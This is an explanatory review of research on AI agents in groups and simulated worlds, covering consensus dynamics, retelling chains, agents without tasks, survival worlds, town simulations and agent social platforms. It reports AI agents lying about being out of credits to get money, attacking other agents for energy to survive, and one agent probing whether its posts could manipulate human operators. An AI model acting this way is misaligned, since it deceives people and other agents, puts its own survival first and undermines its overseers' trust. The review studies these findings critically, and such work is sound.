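In August 2026, several news outlets reported that up to 1,000 AI agents had agreed on a choice without being told to. The study behind the reports first appeared as a preprint by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and then in *Science Advances* as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Its agents earn no points and have no memory. Each starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, k or z. At each step, the program picks one agent, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The prompt refers to the others as "your friends" but contains no instruction to agree with them.

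De Marzo and colleagues describe the opinions of the group with a single number, m, which is +1 if everyone supports the first option, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option roughly follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support k, so that m = 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent picks k with a probability of 0.60, which is the share k already has, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3, the probability is 0.77, and the lead widens. A majority can sustain itself only if β is above 1.

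Complete agreement requires more than that. When everyone supports k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about N · e^(−2β) of them will therefore be dissenting at any time, and this number falls below one only when

β > ½ log N.

That threshold rises from about 1.7 for 30 agents to 3.5 for 1,000, while the majority force tends to weaken as the list of friends gets longer. Each model therefore has a critical group size, beyond which complete agreement becomes extremely unlikely in any reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When 150 Llama 3 agents had to split up after every failure to agree, they ended up in small groups that stayed together.

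The estimates for the largest groups rest on little data, because GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement was measured in three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues also compared the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 relationships, and a press release carried by AlphaGalileo based its headline on the comparison, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. This comparison has even weaker support, because no people took part in the experiment and reading a list of 999 letters is a different task from maintaining relationships. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

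It is also unclear how social the behaviour is. After a list in which most lines end in k, another k is a likely continuation of the text. Changing "friends" to "people" in the prompt made little difference with the most advanced models. A better control would replace the friends with, say, parcels labelled k or z and ask the model to pick a label. If β stayed the same, the agents would be continuing a pattern, and "conformity" would be a misleading name for it. The distinction may not matter much to someone deploying thousands of agents, since the agents would follow the majority either way.

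The options had to be meaningless for this equation to work. When De Marzo and colleagues called them "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that it no longer fitted. A follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, allows for such preferences by adding a term h for the model's leaning:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

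An agent is now undecided when m = −h. With h = 0.3, for example, a 65 to 35 majority for the other side cancels out the model's leaning. The researchers fitted this equation to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, however few supported it at the start. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, the groups chose self-identification when they began evenly split, but almost always chose biological sex when 45 of the 50 agents began on that side. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion also tipped the group to biological sex, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents.

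A group can therefore end up with the opposite opinion to the one its model would favour from an even start. In the earlier experiments groups drifted towards the model's own view, but a large initial majority may override that view when the model leans only weakly. However, the agents here see everyone's opinion but no arguments, and they have no memory or persona, so the outcome could be different in a discussion.

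*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran the naming game with mixed groups of models from seven families and found that the stronger model's preferred name takes over. Its explanation is that models choose the name most common in their memory, and that larger models do this more consistently. Adding a few agents that run on a stronger model to an existing system might therefore change the conventions of the whole system.

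### Stories passed down a chain

Agents can also pass on whole texts. In a transmission chain, the first participant reads a story and retells it, the second retells that version, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists use these chains to find out which kinds of content survive. If each person is slightly more likely to keep one kind of detail, the difference becomes easy to see after several retellings.

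Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield applied the method to ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). They took stories from five earlier studies with people and had the model repeatedly summarise its own summaries. The model tended to preserve the same kinds of content as people had: details that fit gender stereotypes, social information, negative events, threats, and biologically counterintuitive ideas, such as creatures that break the rules of nature. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content is common in the training data, and warn that models could amplify people's preference for it.

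The model's retellings end up similar to people's, but the cause may be different. People in these experiments usually retell a story from memory, so they lose what they forget, whereas a model has the whole story in its prompt and loses only what it leaves out of the summary. The original stories and findings were also in print, so they may have leaked into the model's training data, as in the naming game. Using new stories would reduce that risk. The result is also evidence about AI systems that summarise news for people. That evidence doesn't depend on the comparison with humans, but it comes from one early model.

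Jérémy Perez and colleagues studied much longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They measured how a text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length changed as agents passed it on, and looked for attractors, which are values that texts move towards wherever they start. For example, a chain that begins with an angry complaint about Ellen Voss and one that begins with a glowing endorsement of her might both end in mild approval.

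To find an attractor, one can compare each text's value at the start of the chain, x₀, with its value at the end, x_T, and fit a straight line:

x_T = a + b · x₀

If retelling changed nothing, b would be 1. If the starting text made no difference to the outcome, b would be 0. The strength of the attractor is therefore 1 − b, and its position is the value that the line leaves unchanged:

x* = a / (1 − b)

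Suppose positivity runs from −1 to +1. The complaint about Voss starts at −0.8 and ends at +0.26, and the endorsement starts at +0.8 and ends at +0.58. The line through these points has slope b = 0.2 and intercept a = 0.42, so the attractor has a strength of 0.8 and lies at about +0.53. Over 50 retellings, each one need only move the text just over 3% of the remaining distance to the attractor to produce this result. Nobody would notice a change that small in a single retelling, which is why Perez and colleagues argue that tests of single answers are not enough.

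Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. They were also stronger with open-ended instructions than with more constrained ones, presumably because open-ended instructions leave more for the model to decide. The results also varied by model. An attractor is a good measure of a model's leaning because it shows where the model takes a text when the starting point no longer matters. But it depends on the instruction as well as the model. The same model may have different attractors when told to rephrase a complaint and when told to continue it, and neither is the model's opinion of Voss.

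Errors in scoring the starting texts make b look smaller than it is, so an unreliable toxicity score can make an attractor appear where there is none. Two texts can also reach the same length and positivity while telling completely different stories, so an attractor in one property doesn't mean the content has converged.

In simulated towns, this matters most for gossip. If Dorothy's complaint about the clinic reaches the tenth neighbour as a polite concern about local services, the town may appear to have calmed down when the model has only softened the wording at each retelling. A researcher could check this by passing the complaint along a chain of agents without personas. Any softening that also occurs there can be explained by the model's rewording, without a social cause.

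## Studies that give agents no objective

Agents in the naming game have to choose a name, and agents in a transmission chain have to retell a story. Any such task influences what agents do, so researchers who want to know what they do unprompted leave it out. Szeider (2025) argues in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* that behaviour without a task may also help predict what deployed agents do when they are idle, receive an ambiguous request or encounter an error.

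An agent with no assigned task is still influenced by its setup and training. The model receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede everything else in its input. It can act only through the tools the harness offers, and it keeps only what the memory format stores. It can pick up topics from other agents' messages. Some worlds add survival rules, such as an energy level that must stay above zero. Training has also made some continuations more likely than others. The studies differ in how much of this setup they keep, from one agent with a notebook to a town with elections, credits and arson.

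### One agent left alone

Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, with no other agents present. In each cycle, the model could read and write stored notes or send a message to a human operator, and its closing text became a private note for the next cycle. In the system prompt, Szeider told the model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 designed a variant of an ant-inspired routing algorithm in which a repellent scent marks bad routes. It then wrote a test program and, because it couldn't run code, checked it for errors by reasoning through it. In four runs, the agent investigated its own cognition. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, read its notes first instead, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery.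 In the other seven, the agent theorised about its own nature. One Claude Opus agent compared its identity to a jazz improvisation.

| Model | Projects | Investigating its own cognition | Theorising about its nature | Messages to the operator per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
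| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Szeider calls the behaviour of some models deterministic, but three runs are too few to establish that. A model that chose projects half the time would still choose them in all three runs one time in eight. The evidence for a difference between developers is stronger. All six runs on OpenAI's models produced projects, and none of the nine on Google's and Anthropic's did. If the six project runs were distributed at random among the 15, all six would fall on OpenAI's models once in 5,005 tries. The patterns are less distinct than the counts suggest, though. One Claude Sonnet agent did creative work to test whether skills transfer, and Szeider counted this as self-investigation.

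The prompt also contributed to the introspection. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it to choose what to explore, and said it existed in cycles and had memories that persisted between them. An agent that then writes about exploration, memory and continuity is partly following its instructions. Running the same models with a prompt that left out the remarks about exploration and existence would show how much of the introspection depends on those remarks.

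The operators' replies mattered too, although they were short and came only after an agent had written first. When the Gemini agent that tested its own predictions asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then picked emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of its exchange with the operator, who replied that the game could not be infinite because the operator was mortal. The agent ended its run by concluding that finitude creates meaning. The three models that wrote to the operator most often are also the three that never produced a project. The replies may have encouraged introspection, or introspective agents may have had more to ask. Sending every agent the same stock reply would help distinguish between these explanations.

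### Identical agents that grow apart

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes a simulation of ten agents without personas. The agents ran on a small Llama 2 model and started with no memories at random points on an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares. They differed only in their identifying number and position. At each of 100 steps, each agent wrote a message to any others within five squares, summarised its situation and chose whether to move.

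The grid was empty, but the agents soon began writing about a cave, a hill, some trees and a hidden treasure. These inventions spread among agents close enough to exchange messages, so one group talked about trees and treasure and another about the cave and the hill. The researchers had set no objective, but by the end the agents had invented one. One agent's summary described an alliance of ten explorers hunting for treasure, with a voting system and rotating leaders.

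Takata and colleagues also gave every agent a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents started as the same type. After 100 steps, the agents fell into five types, and Takata and colleagues conclude that individuality can emerge through interaction.

They tested this by varying the message range. In ten trials it was zero, so the agents were isolated, and in others it was wider than in the original run. Agents that could exchange messages ended up with more types among them than isolated agents did, which supports the conclusion. But the most common final type was the same in every condition, including isolation, and it was not the type that nearly all the agents had started with. Repeatedly summarising its situation therefore seems to change an agent's answers even without contact.

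The agents probably diverged less than the number of types suggests. Their answers on three of the test's four scales were almost evenly split at the start, so a few changed answers could give an agent a new type. Agents that read different messages also have different prompts, so some divergence is inevitable. The experiment does not show whether an agent would keep its new character after moving to another group.

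### Fifty agents, ten times over

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, November 2026) is the most thorough test of whether a simulation that gives agents no objective produces similar results each time it runs. The researchers put 50 agents with fixed personas on three invented platforms, for public posts, private messages and group work. The agents wrote their own memories and chose whom to contact, if anyone, but the program prompted any agent that had done nothing for 30 minutes. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point.

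In every run, the agents contacted many others at first and then kept up with only a few. Two agents who talked in one hour had usually stopped by the next. But pairs that had been in touch for seven hours in a row kept talking about 90% of the time, and Alisch and colleagues counted these as lasting pairs.

Some of the same pairs formed in several worlds. This could happen because certain agents are sociable, so Alisch and colleagues compared the results with shuffled data that kept each agent's number of lasting partners but changed who the partners were. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten worlds were 1.9 times as common as in the shuffled data, and pairs that formed in at least five were 2.7 times as common. The particular combination of agents therefore mattered, beyond how sociable each one was.

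Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last. Pairs in which both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions during their first two hours lasted at 1.24 times the usual rate, but this did not improve a prediction based on how much the two talked once they were in contact. In earlier experiments, agents that chose partners from a list of profiles strongly preferred similar ones. Alisch and colleagues suggest that a list makes stable attributes the obvious basis for a choice, which would make the preference partly a product of the experiment.

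The recurring pairs appeared only in the main set-up, which used one Qwen model and one collection of personas. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had more connections and kept more lasting partners, as did Qwen agents that could use only the public feed. The ten runs therefore show how agents behave in this set-up, and changing the model or platform can produce different behavior.

Alisch and colleagues also tested the effects of an agent's persona and its memories separately. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then swapped either personas or accumulated memories between it and 20 ordinary agents. Each swap moved the recipient's questionnaire answers about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and memories had a slightly larger effect. In Takata and colleagues' simulation, where agents had no personas, the stored summaries may account for most of the difference between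 agents.

### Worlds in which agents can die

Survival rules give agents an implicit objective. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In this version, moving uses two units of energy, staying still uses one, and a food source supplies 50. The system prompt includes no instruction to survive, but it does include the rules that agents die when their energy runs out and that they can "attack and kill" others to take their energy. At every step, each agent fills in a form with an optional line for naming a target.

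In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. One attacker's message read, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." An attack could only delay the attacker's death, since 20 units last about 20 steps of standing still and the victim's energy would add about 20 more.

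Masumori and Ikegami interpret this behavior as genuine survival instincts absorbed from human writing. They also link aggression to larger models, though GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference in their preliminary runs, so the word "kill" probably did not cause the aggression.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" made a larger difference. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

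If GPT-4o really did attack less when told it was in a game, that is hard to explain as an instinct, because the agent still lost energy and died under the same rules. Masumori and Ikegami conclude the opposite, that it attacked less because it had treated the original situation as a real threat. Under either interpretation, its behaviour depended on how the prompt described the situation. Szeider's agents, whose prompt did not mention death, never tried to continue beyond the end of their sessions.

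In 2024 the company Altera published Project Sid, a larger world of this kind that placed many agents in the video game Minecraft. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a four-hour run the agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms such as religion. But Alisch and colleagues list Project Sid among the simulations that impose goals, roles or recommendations on agents, and among those that rely on single runs. It is therefore weak evidence about what agents do without an objective, and the same norms might not spread in another run.

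### Emergence AI's five towns

In 2026, the company Emergence AI ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days, all with the same roles, rules and tools. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The crime totals below cover assault, theft and arson, and come from the company's web report, *Emergence World*. The last column comes from Akkil and colleagues at the company, who checked agents' pleas for money against the town's accounts.

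| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | False claims to be out of credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |

Emergence AI ran each town "several times", without saying how many, and published figures from one representative run of each. It reports that the overall pattern was the same every time but the numbers varied. Nobody outside the company can tell from this whether another run of Gemini's town might have produced 400 or 1,000 crimes instead of 683. The totals also depend on how crimes are counted. For the mixed town, the web report gives 352 crimes, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and a count by a language model that also flagged attempts, mentions and lies came to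 600.

The agents in these towns had explicit objectives. Emergence AI acknowledges that each agent had goals connected to its role, but says that the environment as a whole had none. However, the system prompt gave every agent the same "ultimate goal", which was "to live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". According to the prompt, agents would die if their energy reached zero, and they also had to maintain their "influence". It listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, but added that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos".

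Much of this behavior comes from steering. Emergence AI also highlights an agent called Mira that began testing whether public posts could manipulate the human operators, which the company says it did not explicitly program. But Mira's role description told it to run social experiments on other agents, so only the choice of humans as subjects was new.

All five towns had these instructions, however, so the instructions alone can't explain why Gemini's town had 683 crimes and Claude's had none. The model must account for much of that difference. A small flaw in the comparison is that every prompt told the agent which model it was running on, and an agent may behave differently if told, for example, that it is Grok.

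The deaths in GPT-5-mini's town are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". To stay alive, an agent had to earn credits by pitching its achievements to the others, then go home and spend them on energy. GPT-5-mini's agents made little use of the town's tools, and only 21% of the ordinary ones had three or more users. The agents may not have worked out how to get energy, which would look the same in the records as neglecting to survive.

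Claude's town had no crime but the most verified lies. Agents told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down, when their accounts showed that they had money. The total was higher partly because the town survived longer. Its 18 lies in 15 days and Grok's four in about four days both come to roughly one a day. A plea sent to five neighbours also counts as five lies, and all the suspect messages in Claude's town came from about six episodes.

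Akkil and colleagues most emphasize what they call normative drift, in which agents take on the norms of those around them. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. However, Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. The missing roles included the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were both involved in the violence that broke out in Grok's town on the first day. A fair test would compare the same three roles in both towns.

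The evidence about Claude is weaker. Its agents committed no violations in their own town and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three when it threatened and twice robbed a neighbour that had burned down Kade's home. Kade performed 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in Claude's. At its mixed-town rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Even if the difference isn't due to chance, Kade was retaliating against an arsonist, which is different from learning that arson is acceptable.

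### Separating the model, the world and the neighbours

In Grok's town, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator within hours of the start, and the mediator punched back within the same minute. Training may have made Grok more likely than other models to write a fight. The environment also included a punching tool and a mediator instructed to provoke people. The second punch may be a social effect, in that it would not have happened without the first. All three explanations can be true at once, so the useful question is how much each factor contributes.

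| Control | What the researcher changes | What to conclude if the behaviour stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated agents | Agents get the same prompts but no messages from others | It does not require other agents |
| Shuffled partners | Each message goes to a random agent | It does not require particular relationships |
| Swapped models | Another model runs the same world | It is not peculiar to one model |
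| Altered world | The researcher removes one tool, rule or sentence | It does not depend on that feature |
| Repeated runs | Nothing except the random choice of words | It is typical of this set-up |

Suppose that in a version of the mayoral town where nobody has a task, an average of 14 of 25 agents bring up the election on the first day over many runs. Nine mention it in their diaries when they are isolated, and 13 bring it up when their messages go to random partners. Contact with other agents then accounts for five of the 14, and having regular neighbours accounts for only one of those five. If only two isolated agents mention the election when another model runs the town, most of the original nine mentions reflect the first model's tendency to raise the topic.

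Changing every agent's model at once, as in Emergence AI's single-model towns, can't separate the effects of training from those of social dynamics. A Grok agent in an all-Grok town differs from a Claude agent in an all-Claude town in both its model and its neighbours. Placing one Grok agent among nine Claude agents, in each of the ten roles in turn, would separate the two effects. The mixed town is a step in this direction, but it used only one allocation of models to roles.

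After the ten cycles, Szeider's study had each of the six models take over each of the 18 records and rate its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). The average rating ranged from 1.6 when GPT-5 answered to 6.9 when Claude Sonnet did. When the ratings are grouped by the model that wrote the record, the averages range from about 2.5 for o3's records to 7.1 for Sonnet's. The inherited text therefore affected the answer about as much as the model did, which is a good reason not to treat such answers as reports of experience. The result also shows that an agent's early writing can shape its later behaviour without any neighbours.

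Fewer studies shuffle partners during a run. Alisch and colleagues shuffled partners only in the analysis, which can show that certain pairs recur but not what the agents would have done with other partners. When the 1,000-agent polarisation experiment assigned partners at random during the run, two large camps did not last.

### Can agents with nothing at stake cooperate?

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) argues that some social behaviour cannot be studied with language-model agents, however good the controls are. It reasons that cooperation is only a problem for parties whose interests can conflict. A fisher who leaves fish for the others gives something up, but a language model learned to predict text about fishers, and the outcome of a simulated catch cannot benefit or harm it. The paper concludes that such agents can describe cooperation, defection and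 the punishment of rule-breakers but do not take part in them, and that a larger model would be no different.

They exempt conventions, the spread of information and opinion dynamics, since these require only that agents pass things on and update. The argument therefore applies to the thefts, punishments and constitutions of the simulated towns, but not to most of the research on opinions.

To test part of the argument, they had 540 agents, running on three models, draw materials from a shared stock in groups of four. In one condition, the amounts had no consequences. In another, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 in each of eight periods and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, an agent had to take an average of at least

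(8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75.

Afterwards, the agents stated how much they would take for each amount that the others might take. With consequences in place, the Llama agents asked for about 12 units less when others took little, and the Nova agents about 9 less, which brought their requests close to what they needed to survive. The Claude agents' answers did not change. During the game, the Claude agents took 13.4 units on average, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt. None of the 540 agents was a free rider, meaning one that takes as much as possible whatever others do. In a well-known experiment with a different game, about 30% of people were free riders.

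The absence of free riders is weak evidence, as Downes and colleagues admit, because their game contained no conflict of interest. The program granted every request in full, and the state of the stock affected nobody's reserve, so there was nothing to free-ride on. All the agents in a condition also had the same prompt and no personas, which alone could explain why they behaved alike. The bankruptcies are more informative because they show that Claude's agents held back in response to a dilemma that existed only in the description, while missing the one real constraint.

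The best reply to this argument is that it sets a higher standard for language models than for other simulated agents. Downes and colleagues describe Schelling's agents as crude but interested, though a counter on Schelling's board gains nothing by moving. Its "interest" is just a rule that makes it leave some squares and stay on others. If that is enough, an agent that reliably acts to keep its energy above zero has an interest too. Downes and colleagues also grant that a model whose parameters no longer change could in principle pursue an objective that depends on its situation. The remaining question is whether the model's behaviour follows the incentives, which experiments can establish.

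The results so far are mixed. Llama and Nova responded to a reserve that could run out, and Downes and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models became free riders in a game that rewarded free riding. But GPT-4o may have largely stopped attacking because of one sentence that left its energy and its chances of survival unchanged. That behavior is easier to explain if the model was continuing a story than if it was protecting an interest.

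The lack of an objective doesn't undermine claims about AI agents, because an agent that empties another agent's account does the same damage whether or not it has anything to gain. It matters more when simulated cooperation stands in for human cooperation. People cooperate partly according to what they stand to win or lose, so a model that cooperates because its training text presents cooperation as good may wrongly predict what people would do when the incentives change.

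Downes and colleagues propose a test with real conflicts of interest. It would compare ordinary models, the same models with lasting consequences inside the game, and models trained on the consequences of their own choices. They predict that only the trained models will produce a human-like mix of cooperators, free riders and punishers. If ordinary models with varied personas also produced that mix, and adjusted it when the payoffs changed, the result would greatly weaken the claim that ordinary models cannot cooperate.

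## Observing social platforms populated by agents

Emergence AI's towns held ten agents each, and the company wrote every role and rule. On a public platform for agents, thousands of people set up agents in their own way, and researchers read the record afterwards. They get far more agents, a mix of models and instructions, and behaviour that no experimenter scripted. But they can't rerun the platform with one sentence removed to test its effect. They often don't know which model wrote a post, what the agent's owner told it to write, or whether an agent wrote the post.

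### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every account is a language-model agent. A person writes a short description of a character, called a backstory, and the platform runs the character by repeatedly prompting the model to choose an action, such as posting, replying, searching or following, and keeping a memory of what the agent has done. The 2024 study of chatbot communities by He, Rathje and colleagues covered the platform's first 24 days. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

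Hashemi and Macy measured homophily by averaging the embeddings of each agent's posts and comparing agents by cosine similarity. Agents in the same cluster of the follower network were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different clusters. Followers might have grown alike after connecting, so the researchers also looked at the moment of following, and found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent. This doesn't prove that agents preferred similar agents, because they could search for posts by keyword, and an agent that searches for its own topic will mostly find others who write about it.

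Agents' posts resembled their backstories less over time, while connected agents became more alike the longer they had been connected, with similarity rising about sixfold over a year. The same rise occurred among 4,805 agents without backstories. Hashemi and Macy say these results are consistent with social influence, but they call their study descriptive, not causal.

All the agents may also have drifted towards one style. Their posts became easier for a commercial detector to recognise as AI-written as the year went on, which fits that explanation. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), another study of the platform, reports that the platform ran agents on a pool of models, so a change in the pool could have changed many agents at once. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same months would show how much of the rise is specific to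 the connection, much as the re-asking control does for discussion.

To measure toxicity, Hashemi and Macy used Google's Perspective, a program that scores text from 0 to 1, and counted posts above 0.5 as toxic. About 31% of agents wrote at least one toxic post. To measure ideology, they selected posts containing any of 253 political terms and had three copies of GPT-4o mini classify each one, with one copy told to judge as a liberal, one as a conservative and one as a moderate. Each post received the majority's label, and two people settled the ties. This method classified 42,627 posts as liberal and 16,548 as conservative.

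The table compares figures for the agents with published figures for people. Assortativity is 0 when accounts follow others regardless of type and 1 when they follow only their own type.

| Measure | Chirper.ai agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assortativity by toxicity (at least one toxic post) | 0.064 | 0.125 to 0.150 |
| Assortativity by political side | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Political polarisation | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

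The agents' posts were more one-sided than people's, but the agents split into camps much less than people do. The political comparison is rough. Hashemi and Macy excluded agents with few political posts or a weak leaning, which left only 1,988, and dropping the moderates may have raised the polarisation score. The human figures also come from studies that classified people differently.

### Moltbook, a forum for agents

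Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is usually described as a Reddit solely for AI bots (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, and vote posts up or down, while humans are only supposed to watch.

Most agents join Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner installs an instruction file from Moltbook, which tells the agent to fetch a second file from the site every 30 minutes and follow its steps, which are to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. No experimenter scripts the agents, but the platform gives them a checklist and can change it for all of them at once.

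Within days, accounts on the site had discussed their own consciousness, founded a crustacean-themed religion and published manifestos against humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of the famous posts. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, asked whether the accounts were interacting socially or only reacting separately to the same posts.

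Later studies reached conflicting conclusions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found many of the statistical regularities of human forums in agents' behavior. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents respond to upvotes and enforce community norms. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) concluded that agents ignore feedback and each other.

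| Study | Period in 2026 | Sample | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 6,159 agents, 13,875 posts | Reply network, depth of threads, duplicate messages |
| Li | First 14 days | 55,932 agents, 226,938 posts | Regularity of posting times |
| Li and colleagues | First weeks | Agents with at least 10 posts, for changes in content | Changes after feedback and contact, against random baselines |
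| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 148,335 agents, 1.04 million posts | Match with persona, response to upvotes, complaints |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 120,811 authors, 1.31 million posts | Replies, topics, effects of new instructions |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | 184,909 agents, 4.19 million posts | Distribution of attention, shape and lifetime of discussions |

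### Human-like curves without human-like conversation

On Moltbook, as on Reddit, a few posts attract enormous discussions, while most get few comments. The rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. De Marzo and colleagues found the same decay in groups of posts from seven different months.

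Upvotes are the main exception. On Reddit they grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments S, but on Moltbook

average upvotes ∝ S^0.79.

A discussion ten times as large gets only about six times as many upvotes. Downvotes can't explain the gap, because they make up only 0.31% of votes. De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out the poster's standing and contentious content as explanations, but did not identify the cause.

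Curves like these reveal little about individual agents. Suppose each agent comments on post i with probability

P(i) = nᵢ / Σ nⱼ,

where nᵢ is the number of comments the post already has. Posts that get a few early comments will pull far ahead of the rest, as they do on human forums. No agent has to change its opinion or even understand the post, and a feed that shows busy discussions first could produce much the same effect. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that simple copying rules reproduced such lopsided distributions among agents that used a public wiki in June 2026.

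Holtz found that any two connected agents were on average 2.91 replies apart, slightly closer than people on Facebook in the early 2010s, but similarly notes that short paths also occur in systems with no social life. About 93.5% of comments got no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. Over a longer period, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. De Marzo and colleagues found somewhat more nesting in discussions with at least 25 comments, but the typical maximum depth was still only three, and it hardly grew with the size of the discussion.

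The studies even differ on how often agents return contact. Holtz reports reciprocity of 19.7%, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, and Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* 1.1%. Holtz studied the first days of a much smaller community and counted replies to both posts and comments, while Li counted only comments on posts. Spam accounts that comment en masse also lower reciprocity by adding one-way links. On Chirper.ai, 42.8% of follows were mutual, about the same as among people, but following an account back takes only one action and no conversation.

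In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting (2026) considers comparisons with human networks not very useful because agents have different motives and ways of communicating. This is reasonable if the goal is only to learn how agents behave, but any claim that their behaviour is human-like still requires the comparison.

### How to test for influence

Li and colleagues looked for influence in what individual agents wrote next. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten, and within each window picked out the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. They then measured whether the next window moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

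net progress = (change in distance from the worst posts) − (change in distance from the best posts)

Suppose Dorothy posts on such a forum, and her complaints about the clinic do well while her gardening tips do badly. In her next ten posts, her distance from the complaints falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and her distance from the tips rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Her net progress is 0.05 − (−0.10) = 0.15. She may have responded to the votes, or she may have written more about the clinic because it was in the news.

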